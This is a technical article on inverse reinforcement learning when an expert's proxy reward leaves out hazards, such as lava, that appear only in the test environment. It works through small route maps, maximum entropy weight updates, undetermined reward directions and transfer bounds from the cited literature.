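# Inverse reinforcement learning when the expert's proxy reward omits hazards found in the test environment

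## The problem and the terms needed to state it

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer an agent's goals from its recorded behaviour. The observed agent, usually a person, is called the expert. The output is a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation according to how desirable it is. An engineer can give that function to a robot, which then works out its own behaviour, often in a place where the expert never demonstrated anything. A problem arises when the new place contains a danger that the old one lacked. The expert never had to take that danger into account, so the reward function behind her behaviour may not penalise it.

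### Alice, Rob and the lava

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the failure with an engineer, Alice, and her robot, Rob. Alice wants Rob to reach a target location and expects it to encounter mostly grass lawns and dirt paths. She trains a perception system to tell these terrains apart, then writes a reward function that uses its output and favours reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass where possible. Once deployed, Rob encounters lava and drives into it.

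The paper gives two slightly different accounts of the cause. In its illustration, Alice never thinks of lava and leaves it out of the reward, so crossing it does not reduce Rob's reward. In the text, the perception system also fails. It has only encountered ordinary terrain, so it returns a meaningless label for lava, and the reward Rob computes from that label is arbitrary. In both accounts Rob maximises the reward function it has, so a better planner would not have prevented the failure.

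Now suppose that Alice writes no reward function and instead steers Rob by hand over the same grass and dirt, so that an IRL algorithm can work out what she wants. She no longer has to list everything that matters, but she still has no lava to steer around. The algorithm can infer from her routes that she prefers dirt to grass and short routes to long ones. It cannot infer whether she wants to avoid lava, because a driver who dreaded lava would have taken the same routes as one who did not care about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same observation about written rewards, noting that in the lava-free settings Alice considered, a reward that penalised lava would have led to the same behaviour as the one she wrote.

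### Decision problems, features and inverse reinforcement learning

Researchers usually state such problems as a Markov decision process, or MDP. In the version that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, an MDP has five parts:

- a set of states (here, the cells of a map);
- a set of actions (the moves);
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s;
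- a reward function r;
- a horizon H, the number of steps available.

Many papers, including *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018), replace the horizon with a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and an optimal policy maximises the expected total reward. A trajectory, written ξ, is a single run through the MDP, which here means one route across the map.

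Rewards for whole maps would be unwieldy if every cell needed its own number, so most methods describe cells by features. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as "is grass", and a feature count is its total along a trajectory. A linear reward multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results:

r(ξ) = w₁φ₁(ξ) + w₂φ₂(ξ) + … + wₖφₖ(ξ)

Here φ₁(ξ) is the count of the first feature along the route and w₁ is its weight. A route over six cells of dirt and two of grass earns 6 × w(dirt) + 2 × w(grass). The weights express preferences only about the listed features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, assumes that the expert maximises a linear combination of known features, so the list is fixed before the expert moves. If "is lava" is on the list, every demonstration over grass and dirt has a lava count of zero, and the lava term is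 zero whatever its weight. If "is lava" is not on the list, there is no lava weight to learn.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for a good policy. IRL starts from an MDP without its reward function, together with a set of trajectories or the expert's whole policy, and looks for the reward function that best explains them. The central difficulty is that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell (2000) identified this problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and called it degeneracy. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration. IRL methods therefore need another rule for choosing among the candidates, and Ng and Russell proposed preferring rewards under which the expert's policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible.

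### Three reward functions and two environments

Alice's case involves three reward functions that are easy to run together, and two decision problems.

| Term | Meaning | In Alice's case |
|---|---|---|
| Training MDP | The decision problem in which the expert demonstrates | Maps of dirt and grass |
| Test MDP | The decision problem in which the agent later acts | Maps of dirt, grass and lava |
| True reward | What the expert wants in every environment, including those she has not considered | Reach the target quickly, keep off the grass, avoid lava |
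| Proxy reward | The simpler reward she acts on or writes down, adequate in the training MDP | Reach the target quickly, keep off the grass |
| Recovered reward | The reward function that IRL returns from her demonstrations | Estimated weights for target, dirt and grass, and some default for lava |
| Hazard | A terrain or state that the true reward penalises heavily and the proxy reward leaves out | Lava |

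The recovered reward can differ from the proxy reward because the demonstrations are few, noisy or ambiguous. Better data and algorithms can reduce that error, and much of the IRL literature is about doing so. The proxy reward differs from the true reward because the expert left something out, so more demonstrations over dirt and grass would not reveal the lava penalty. Even perfect IRL, which would recover exactly the function the expert acted on, would give Rob a reward with no lava penalty.

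The word "true" tends to obscure the difference between the proxy and the reward the designer actually wants. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) uses "the expert's true reward" for the function under which the demonstrations are optimal, a common usage in IRL. In Alice's case, that function may be only the proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reserve "true" for what the designer actually wants. A theorem that guarantees recovery of the true reward in the IRL sense may therefore guarantee recovery of only the proxy, so it is worth checking which sense an author means before relying on the result.

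### Why recover a reward instead of copying the behaviour

Behavioural cloning is a more direct way to learn from Alice. It fits a policy to the demonstrations without using a reward function, so that the robot does in each state what the expert did there. The argument for learning a reward function instead goes back to Ng and Russell, who held that the reward function, not the policy, is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

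A copied policy might amount to an instruction such as "turn left at this map cell". If there is a wall to the left of that cell, the instruction is useless, but the robot can still use the weights on dirt and grass to plan a new route. Arora and Doshi note that a slight change in how reliably actions succeed can make a learned policy unusable without changing the preferences behind it. They also describe a well-known success in which researchers used IRL to learn an expert helicopter operator's preferences over 24 features from recorded flights, then used the resulting reward to train a remotely controlled helicopter in advanced manoeuvres.

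All of this holds only if the expert's reward covers the new environment, a condition the slogan omits. Arora and Doshi come close to stating it. They write that if the learner's environment contains new states, the learned reward function likely "simply needs to be extended" to them, while a learned policy would have to be discarded if the new states are significant. The extension may be simple for a patch of gravel, but for lava it is the whole problem, because Rob cannot get lava's reward value from the demonstrations.

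### New transitions and new terrain

The test MDP can differ from the training MDP in two ways, and the claim about transfer fares very differently under each.

The transitions between states may change while the states stay the same. Rain makes the grass slippery, or a fence closes a path, but every cell is still of a type that the expert has dealt with. Most of the theory covers this case, and transfer sometimes works well in it. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) includes a small experiment on randomly generated MDPs with 16 states and 4 actions. The recovered reward matched the true one when it was restricted to depend on the state alone, and the policy computed from it was optimal under a new set of transitions. When the reward could also depend on the action, the resulting policy did only marginally better than random choice.

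Without some such restriction, a reward learned under one set of transitions need not have the right optimal policies under another. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for the standard models of how an expert behaves, even if the transitions differ in only one state. This happens because a reward can depend on where a move ends up, while behaviour depends only on the average reward over the possible endings. Suppose that a move leads left or right with equal probability. A reward function that gives 1 for either ending has the same average as one that gives 2 for left and 0 for right, so no demonstration can distinguish them. If the move always leads right in the new environment, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

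Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give conditions under which a reward learned from one expert transfers to small changes in the transitions, and a reward learned from two or more experts with sufficiently different transitions transfers to any change. Transfer is easier when only the start state changes. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a guarantee for this case as trivial, but the analysis behind it compares rewards by their optimal policies over all states, including states that the recorded routes may never reach.

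These results give little help with lava, because lava is new terrain. The guarantees of Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the agent visits every state with at least some minimum frequency, whatever policy it follows. Adding lava to the training MDP as an unreachable state, which then becomes reachable in the test MDP, breaks that assumption. Restricting rewards to states does not help either, since the expert never entered the lava state and its reward is therefore unknown. New transitions can make a recovered reward misleading about places the expert knew, whereas there may have been no information about new terrain at all.

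### How the problem took shape

Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and his paper with Andrew Ng followed two years later. Russell and Ng wanted to find a reward that explains an expert's behaviour, and they took for granted that the expert had the right reward.

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) looked at reinforcement learning from the perspective of whoever supplies the reward. In the reward design problem that grew out of this work, a designer has a measure of success, a range of environments and a set of reward functions she could give the agent. If the agent has limited abilities, the best reward to give it may differ from the measure of success, so a proxy reward can be a sensible choice.

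*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives an example of a badly chosen reward. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase of water in its path. The paper calls this a negative side effect. It argues that an objective covering only one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest, so an agent may cause major disruption for a tiny gain on the task. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over, but there are too many such hazards to list. Alice's problem is harder because the vase is in the room, where a careful designer might notice it, while the lava is not on any map she has seen.

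Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined these ideas in 2017. They kept the reward design problem but assumed that the designer, rather than the agent, was limited and could make mistakes. They then defined inverse reward design (IRD) as the problem of inferring the true reward from the proxy reward and the training MDP for which the designer chose it. IRD uses a written reward function as evidence, while IRL uses behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the two as complementary and use IRL techniques to approximate the IRD calculation. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) addressed the same inference problem.

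Someone who has demonstrations from one environment and must deploy an agent in another can start with a map small enough to calculate by hand, to see how a hazard missing from the recovered reward affects the agent's route. The next step is to find out which parts of the reward the demonstrations determine and which they leave open. One can then treat the recovered reward as evidence about the true reward and infer a range of candidates. The range can include a reward that penalizes lava only if the features and prior assumptions allow for one, so one must decide how to represent unforeseen hazards before planning. The agent then has to choose a route even when the best route differs between candidate rewards. If caution sacrifices too much reward, the agent can ask the expert a question or request a demonstration somewhere new. The last step is to test the whole system on terrain that the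 expert never saw.

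## How the recovered reward leads the agent into the hazard

A map with two routes is enough to quantify Alice's failure. The map and its rewards are invented for illustration. The true reward is −1 for each cell of dirt, −3 for grass and −100 for lava. Alice's proxy reward has the same values for dirt and grass but no lava term. Both routes end at the target, so its reward doesn't affect the comparison.

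### The two-route map

On the training map, Alice can reach the target over 6 cells of dirt or 4 cells of grass. The dirt route is longer, but she takes it because it scores −6 and the grass route scores −12. On the test map, the agent can take a detour over 8 cells of dirt or a shortcut over 2 cells of dirt and 2 of lava.

| Map | Route | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 6 dirt | −6 | −6 |
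| Training | 4 grass | −12 | −12 |
| Test | 8 dirt (detour) | −8 | −8 |
| Test | 2 dirt, 2 lava (shortcut) | −2 | −202 |

Suppose IRL recovers the proxy exactly, with lava at 0. The agent compares −8 for the detour with −2 for the shortcut and takes the shortcut. The shortcut's true value is −202, which is 194 worse than the detour. On the training map, the two reward columns agree for every route, so no amount of testing there would have shown Alice the problem.

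The agent also takes the shortcut at lava weights other than 0. With a lava weight of w(lava), the shortcut scores −2 + 2 × w(lava), which beats the detour's −8 whenever w(lava) is above −3. An agent that rates lava at −2.9, almost as bad as grass, still drives into it. At −3 the routes tie, and the agent prefers the detour only below −3. All of these weights fit Alice's demonstrations equally well.

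The size of the loss depends on the true reward for lava, which the proxy omits. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) discusses an existing definition under which a proxy is "hackable" if it ranks one policy strictly above another that is strictly better under the true reward. Alice's proxy is hackable because it ranks the shortcut above the detour. The paper objects that hackability does not determine how bad the result will be. On the two-route map, for example, if the true reward for lava were −3.5 a cell, the agent would make the same wrong choice but lose 1 instead of 194.

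### How maximum entropy IRL sets the weights

So far the lava weight of 0 has been an assumption. To see where it comes from, one has to look inside an IRL method. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started from the same ambiguity that Ng and Russell had found, and noticed a further one: many different mixtures of routes have the same average feature counts. They chose the mixture that matches the expert's counts and expresses no preference beyond that. When moves have certain outcomes, as on the two-route map, this choice gives each route ξ the probability

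P(ξ | w) = exp(r(ξ)) / Z(w)

Here r(ξ) is the linear reward of the route under the weights w, and Z(w) is the sum of exp(r) over all available routes, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each additional unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely. The formula describes a driver who usually takes the best route and occasionally takes a worse one.

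Learning then means finding the weights that make the demonstrated routes as probable as possible:

1. Average the expert's feature counts over her demonstrations.
2. Choose starting weights.
3. Use the current weights to compute the probability of every route, and from those the feature counts that the model expects.
4. Change each weight in proportion to the expert's count minus the expected count.
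5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the counts match.

The difference in step 4 is the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which the demonstrations become more probable:

gradient for wᵢ = (expert's average count of feature i) − Σ P(ξ | w) φᵢ(ξ)

The sum runs over all available routes. A real map has too many to list, so Ziebart and colleagues compute the expected visits to each state with one backward and one forward pass through the map. They applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh. On average, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.79% of the distance, more than any competing method's. The model described a route by 22 counts covering road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn, so it would have treated a flooded street like any other street of its type.

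### Why the lava weight never moves

On the two-route map, hold the dirt weight at −1 and start grass and lava at 0. The grass route then has a reward of 0 and the dirt route −6, so the model expects Alice to drive over the grass almost every time. She takes the dirt instead. Rounded to one decimal place, the first update looks like this:

| Feature | Alice's count | Model's expected count | Gradient |
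|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt | 6.0 | 0.0 | (weight held at −1) |
| Grass | 0.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 |
| Lava | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Alice's count is zero for both grass and lava, but only the grass weight changes. The model predicted that she would cross some grass, and she crossed none, so the update lowers the grass weight. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the expected lava count matches Alice's count of exactly zero at every update, whatever happens to the other weights. The lava weight therefore never leaves its starting value. Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) got this result with a simulated robot in *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*. The robot's weight for mud, a terrain absent from training, came out at 0.000.

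If a programmer set the initial lava weight to −10, the agent would take the detour, but its caution would come from the programmer rather than from Alice's driving. Training might also remove that caution. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for uncertainty in the measured feature counts amounts to penalising the absolute size of the weights. This penalty pulls the lava weight towards 0 from any starting value, because nothing in the demonstrations counteracts it.

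The method also guarantees that once the counts match, the learner earns as much as the expert did, regardless of the expert's actual weights. This holds on the training map even if lava is worth −100, since the learner and the expert both have a lava count of zero there. The guarantee doesn't extend to the test map, where the agent has no expert counts to match and has only the weights, one of which is left over from step 2.

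### Why dirt stays at −1

The dirt weight is fixed because two routes allow only one comparison. The probability of Alice's choice depends on the difference between the rewards of the routes, 6 × w(dirt) − 4 × w(grass), and her proxy makes that difference 6. Many pairs of weights give the same difference, and Skalse and Abate's theorems deal with this kind of ambiguity in general. Setting dirt to −1 fixes the scale, so a difference of 6 requires grass to be −3. Ziebart and colleagues likewise needed a unit for their road costs, which they reported in seconds with interstate driving fixed at 65 miles per hour.

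If every weight instead starts at zero, the two training routes are equally likely at first, so the expected counts are 3 cells of dirt and 2 of grass. Alice's counts are 6 and 0, so the gradient is +3 for dirt and −2 for grass, and the dirt weight becomes positive. If learning stops when the difference in reward between the routes reaches 6, the weights end up at about +0.69 for dirt and −0.46 for grass. These weights explain the training data well, but they reward the agent for every extra cell of dirt.

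On the test map, that agent would score the detour at about 5.5 and the shortcut at 1.4. It would avoid the lava because its reward favors longer drives, and a hundred cells of dirt would score higher than either route. Alice wants the robot to arrive quickly, so each cell has to reduce the total reward, as a dirt weight of −1 does.

The method settles on exactly −3 for grass only if Alice makes mistakes at the rate the model predicts, which here means taking the grass about once in 404 trips. If she never takes the grass, its gradient stays slightly negative and its weight keeps drifting downwards. Neither case affects the weight for lava.

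### Wary experts, unaware experts and lava in training

The reward that an IRL method recovers can lack a lava penalty for different reasons, depending on what the expert wants and what the training map contains. In this section, an expert is "wary" if her own reward includes the −100 penalty for lava, and "unaware" if she acts on the proxy reward.

| Expert | Lava on the training map? | What she does | Lava weight that IRL returns |
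|---|---|---|---|
| Wary | No | Takes the dirt | Starting value |
| Unaware | No | Takes the dirt | Starting value |
| Unaware | Yes | Crosses the lava | About 0, learned from her driving |

When the map has no lava, the wary and the unaware expert both value the dirt route at −6 and the other route at −12, and both take the dirt in about 403 trips out of 404. Observing these trips therefore gives no evidence about which expert made them.

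*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (2020) claims more broadly that expert demonstrations alone cannot show an intention to avoid danger. That is too strong for maximum entropy IRL, which learned to penalise grass from a driver who almost never touched it, but it holds when the driver could never have reached the danger.

Ten thousand trips on the same map would include about 25 over the grass, enough to estimate the grass weight closely, but the gradient for lava would still be zero. Some experimental evidence suggests that collecting more demonstrations is the wrong remedy. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people showed a robot arm how to carry a mug, after an initial set of demonstrations had neglected one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. Extra demonstrations without guidance lowered the quality of the learned reward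 slightly, by 0.018 on a normalised scale. When the robot first named the neglected feature, and the learner weighted the new demonstrations accordingly, the reward improved by 0.021.

These are small changes in a small study, and the participants had been through all four objectives beforehand, so they knew that the laptop mattered. An expert who is unaware of a hazard has less to offer, because she has formed no preference about it that extra attention to her driving could reveal.

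### When the expert drives through the hazard

The problem is worse if the training map contains lava and the expert doesn't know what it does. This is hard to imagine with real lava, but easier with ground that can support a person but not a heavy robot. Someone steering the robot from a distance might see nothing to avoid.

If Alice demonstrates on the test map using the proxy reward, she takes the shortcut because it scores −2 and the other route scores −8. The probability of that choice is 99.75% under a lava weight of 0, 50% under a weight of −3, and about 1 in 10⁸⁴ under the true weight of −100. After ten crossings, the data are about a thousand times as probable under a weight of 0 as under −3. Under the method, these demonstrations count as strong evidence that lava is harmless, whereas previously there was no evidence either way.

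These demonstrations would also undo a precaution such as starting the lava weight at −100. Training on a map without lava would leave that weight unchanged, at least if nothing penalises large weights. On this map, the model's expected number of lava cells is about 0 and Alice crosses two, so the gradient is about +2. Training therefore raises the weight until it is close to 0, and each new demonstration makes the mistake harder to reverse.

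The inference is sound given its premise, which is that Alice weighed the lava and did not mind it. Merker and colleagues make that premise explicit. In their model, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to

exp(Σ βᵢ wᵢ φᵢ(ξ))

where βᵢ measures how consistently the demonstrator attends to feature i. If β for lava is zero, every lava weight makes the crossing equally probable, so the crossing is no evidence about lava at all. Standard maximum entropy IRL has no separate β for each feature and reads inattention as indifference.

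Both readings predict Alice's driving equally well, so checking predictive accuracy would not distinguish them. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about misspecified models in IRL, cite Steinhardt's earlier argument that machine learning is good at predicting observed signals accurately but offers less help with inferring unobserved values correctly. The lava weight is one such unobserved value. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that a very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward.

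However, a robot that starts from a wrong premise may not be confident in the reward it infers. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) simulated a person who wants to avoid lava but considers only routes that end at the goal. She overlooks a lava-free route and demonstrates a long one that runs into lava. The robot assumes that she considered the lava-free route and rejected it, so it arrives at a distribution over rewards that is badly wrong, but less certain than the one it would have reached with the right assumption. The result applies only partly to Alice, because she lacks a penalty, whereas this person lacked an option. In the extreme cases that Freedman and colleagues describe, the robot updates towards the opposite of the true reward.

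They also suggest that a robot should fall back on a safe baseline policy when it observes a choice that is impossible under its model. A crossing with a probability of 1 in 10⁸⁴ would surely qualify, but only if someone had already assigned lava a reward of −100 and the robot checked the demonstrations against that value.

The obvious remedy, collecting demonstrations on a map with lava, is therefore risky. If Alice is wary of lava, she takes the detour, and the inferred lava weight falls below −3. This corrects the agent's choice on the two-route map but can't distinguish a weight of −10 from −100. If Alice is unaware of the hazard, her demonstrations teach the agent to cross the lava. Her earlier trips over grass and dirt don't show whether she is wary or unaware.

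### How this differs from goal misgeneralization

The behaviour of Alice's robot looks like goal misgeneralization, which Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, define as competent pursuit of an unintended goal on inputs unlike those seen in training. Both problems arise because two goals can lead to the same behaviour in training and to different behaviour elsewhere, which *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls goal-environment ambiguity. In goal misgeneralization, however, the learned policy can follow a proxy goal even when the training reward is entirely correct, whereas Alice's robot has an optimal policy for a recovered reward that is wrong.

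The preferences that training leaves open also have different sources. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular shape and colour in mazes, then offered them pairs of objects in new combinations. The agents' preferences were fairly coherent, in that a single score per object predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. Shape usually counted for more than colour. The training reward did not require these preferences, which came from the way the networks learn. In the two-route map, the agent's preference about lava comes from the number the programmer entered for it.

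The remedies also differ. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was nearly always in the top-left corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse learned to head for the corner unless the cheese was somewhere else in roughly 10% of the mazes. Methods that seek out the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score needed only 1%. These methods work because a mouse that runs to the wrong corner misses its reward, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is reliable in the situations that separate the two goals. Alice's recovered reward is unreliable on maps with lava, where it would give the robot −2 for the shortcut and −8 for the detour. Training on those maps would therefore reinforce crossing the lava.

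## Checking which parts of the reward the demonstrations determine

Before using a recovered reward, an engineer can check which parts of it the demonstrations could have determined. On a small map, she can do this by hand. She lists the feature counts of every route the expert could have taken, proposes a change to the weights, and works out how much the change adds to each route's reward. If it adds the same amount to every route, the change is an undetermined direction. The expert behaves as before, so no demonstration on that map can show whether the expert's reward includes the change.

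On the training half of the two-route map, one route crosses 6 cells of dirt and the other crosses 4 cells of grass. Lowering the lava weight by 100 changes neither route's total reward, so it is an undetermined direction. Lowering the grass weight by 1 reduces the grass route's total reward by 4 and leaves the dirt route's unchanged. That changes how often Alice would take the grass route, so her driving provides information about the grass weight.

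### Where undetermined directions come from

The weight on lava is undetermined because every available route has a lava count of zero. A weight can also be undetermined when its feature appears in every demonstration. Suppose the only way to the target leads through a gate. A gate weight of −50 lowers the reward of every route by 50, so it doesn't change which route Alice takes. If the test map has a way round the gate, the robot needs to know this weight but can't infer it from her driving. Counting how often a feature appears in the demonstrations is therefore a poor substitute for the check.

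Part of the reward can also be undetermined because no policy can reach some states. Some methods give every cell its own weight instead of one weight per terrain. The weight of a patch of grass behind a locked fence then affects no route, so it stays undetermined even after Alice has shown how she values grass elsewhere. If all grass shares one weight, the fenced patch has the same weight as the grass she could reach. A time limit can also make cells unreachable, since a cell twelve moves away is out of reach in a ten-move run.

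Potential shaping can alter the reward of every move and still leave behaviour the same. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and replaces the reward for moving from s to s′ with

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The agent earns a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and pays it back on the way down, so along a route everything cancels except at the two ends. Skalse and Abate show that over an endless discounted run only −Φ(s₀) remains, where s₀ is the starting state. Every run from the same start therefore changes by the same amount. They also prove the converse: a change that shifts all runs from a given start by one constant must be potential shaping, apart from changes to moves that the agent cannot reach from there.

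On the two-route map, without discounting, a potential that rises by 2 per dirt cell and 3 per grass cell reaches 12 at the target by either route, since 6 × 2 = 4 × 3. Adding these increases to Alice's weights of −1 for dirt and −3 for grass gives +1 and 0, and the dirt route still scores 6 more than the grass route. Starting from zero, maximum entropy IRL reached the odd weights of +0.69 and −0.46, which differ from Alice's by about 0.85 times the same increases.

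The same additions to the terrain weights don't cancel on the test map. They add 16 to the detour's total reward and 4 to the shortcut's, so they favour the longer drive. Fixing the dirt weight at −1 rules out these additions but leaves the lava weight undetermined.

### Why the posterior on lava equals the prior

A Bayesian version of IRL returns a probability distribution over the weights, so one might expect it to register its own ignorance about lava. It does so only by returning the distribution that the programmer supplied. Write w_L for the lava weight, w for the other weights and D for the demonstrations, and suppose the prior treats w_L and w as independent. Then

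p(w_L, w | D) ∝ p(D | w, w_L) p(w) p(w_L) = p(D | w) p(w) p(w_L)

p(w_L | D) = p(w_L)

The equality in the first line holds because no available route crosses lava, so w_L does not affect the probability of any route. Integrating over w then gives the second line. The distribution over w_L stays equal to the prior, however many demonstrations there are.

If the prior correlates the weights, the distribution over the lava weight can change without any evidence about lava. Suppose a normal prior gives the grass and lava weights a mean of 0, equal variances and a correlation of 0.5. If the demonstrations then fix the grass weight at −3, the mean of the lava weight moves to −1.5 and its variance falls by a quarter. Both changes come entirely from the assumed correlation, although they may look like something the method learned about lava.

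A cap on the overall size of the weights also links them, and here its effect is worse. Suppose the squares of the weights can sum to at most 16. Dirt at −1 and grass at −3 use up 10, leaving 6 for lava, so the lava weight cannot fall below about −2.45. The agent takes the shortcut at any lava weight above −3, so it enters the lava under every reward in this posterior. Such caps are common. For example, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's algorithm requires the absolute values of all rewards to sum to at most 1.

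Comparing the prior and posterior for each weight is still worthwhile. If they match, the demonstrations have probably added no information about that weight. A difference can come from either the demonstrations or the prior, so the engineer has to find out which caused it.

### When the transitions change

The cases so far changed the terrain but not the transitions. When the transitions change, a reward that depends on where a move ends can mislead even about familiar terrain. Skalse and Abate prove that if the expert follows the maximum causal entropy model, the form of maximum entropy IRL suited to uncertain outcomes, the expert's policy determines such a reward up to potential shaping and shifts of reward between an action's possible outcomes that leave the action's average reward unchanged. They prove the same for the Boltzmann-rational model, in which the expert chooses better actions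 with exponentially higher probability.

Demonstrations determine less about the reward when the expert never errs. If Alice always took the dirt, we could infer only that 4 cells of grass score below −6 in total, so the grass weight is below −1.5. We can estimate the weight at −3 because she occasionally drives over the grass and we assume an error rate.

Suppose an action leads to next states with probabilities p in the training MDP and different probabilities q in the test MDP. We can add an amount k(s′) to the action's reward for each next state s′, choosing k to average zero under p and any number we like under q. This leaves the expert's behaviour in the training MDP unchanged but can give the action any expected reward in the test MDP.

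Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a robot on a slippery grid. When the robot tries to move right, it lands directly to the right or on one of the two diagonal cells on that side, with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 3 for landing directly to the right and nothing for the diagonals, while another gives −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for each diagonal. Both give the same amounts with opposite signs for the matching cells on the left. (These numbers are not from Skalse and Abate, but fit their example.) On the slippery grid, trying to move right earns an average of 1 under either function, so the two lead to the same behaviour. On a grid with a firm surface, the robot would go right under the first function and left under the second.

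They also measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and show that after any change in transitions, however small, some rewards compatible with the expert's policy are at distance 1 from each other.

They prove a similar result for a change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions affect where it goes. Suppose an agent can go straight to its destination or stop at an intermediate state. Potential shaping with γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1,000 at the intermediate state adds 900 to the reward when the agent arrives there and subtracts 1,000 when it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the subtraction is discounted to 900 and the two cancel. With 0.95, it is discounted to 950, so stopping lowers the agent's total discounted reward by 50.

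### Learning from one expert or two

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reach a more favourable conclusion because they assume more. Their rewards come from a bounded set and depend only on the state and the action, which rules out moving reward between possible next states. Their experts all pursue the same reward and give every available action some probability. They also require every policy to visit each state with at least some minimum frequency, and new terrain violates this assumption. Under these assumptions, a slight change in the transitions can do only limited harm, whereas Skalse and Abate place no limit on the added amounts k(s′).

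Under these assumptions, one expert's policy determines the reward up to potential shaping. A second expert with the same reward but different transitions narrows it further. Potential shaping compares the potential of the present state with the expected potential of the next one, so a change that cancels under one set of transitions generally does not cancel under another. Earlier work, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour review, turned this into a rank condition:

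rank [E − γP⁰, E − γP¹] = 2|S| − 1

Here |S| is the number of states. The matrix E copies each state's potential to all its actions, while P⁰ and P¹ average the potential over the next states in the two environments. The columns of each block span the |S|-dimensional space of reward changes produced by potential shaping in one environment. Both spaces include adding the same constant to every reward, so the rank is at most 2|S| − 1. If the rank equals 2|S| − 1, the spaces share only these constant shifts, and the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant.

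The condition requires the learner to know both experts' policies exactly, but demonstrations provide only estimates. The learner therefore has to accept any reward under which both experts are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use a two-state MDP to show how badly this can turn out. The good state gives a reward of 1 per step and the bad state gives 0. In the first environment, the agent lands in the bad state with probability 0.75, whatever it does. In the second, the probability is 0.25, except that one action taken in the bad state raises it by a small amount β.

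The experts have almost no influence over where they go, so their behaviour hardly depends on their reward. The negated reward fits the first expert's behaviour perfectly and the second's with an error that shrinks as β does. The rank condition still holds for every β above zero. In a third environment, the agent can stay in the good state or leave it by choosing a particular action. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent with the negated reward tends to leave and scores about 4.81 below the best achievable score.

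They therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how different the two environments are. Principal angles generalise the angle between two lines to larger subspaces, here the two sets of potential shaping changes. The smallest angle is always zero, because both sets contain the constant shifts. The next one, θ₂, determines how well the reward transfers. If both experts are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then under any transitions an agent using that reward is within

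ε = ε̂ / [η σ sin²(θ₂ / 2)]

of the best score, where η and σ are constants that depend on the MDP and on how random the experts are. Halving a small angle makes the bound about four times as large. In the example with the reversed reward, the angle is close to zero whenever β is.

For a single expert, the bound under new transitions P is

ε_P = (2/η) max{2ε̂/σ, D² sin²(θ_max)}

where D is the largest distance between two rewards in the permitted set and θ_max is the largest principal angle between the old transitions and the new. More demonstrations reduce ε̂, but they have no effect on the term with θ_max. A single expert is therefore enough only for environments close to her own.

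The constants in these bounds can be very large. With Shannon entropy as the source of randomness, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one factor alone is 4¹², or nearly 17 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour describe their results as sufficient conditions for the worst case. In practice, the results are more useful for choosing which environments to combine. In their grid-world experiment, one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind of the same strength. As the wind grew stronger, the angle between the two environments widened, and the recovered reward transferred better to two other grids, one with a south wind and one with no wind but with the effects of the actions swapped.

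Two experts who drive over dirt and grass, one in dry weather and one in rain, may satisfy the angle condition for the terrain they can reach. Neither can reach lava, so their demonstrations are compatible with any reward weight on lava.

### Directions in which the optimal value curves

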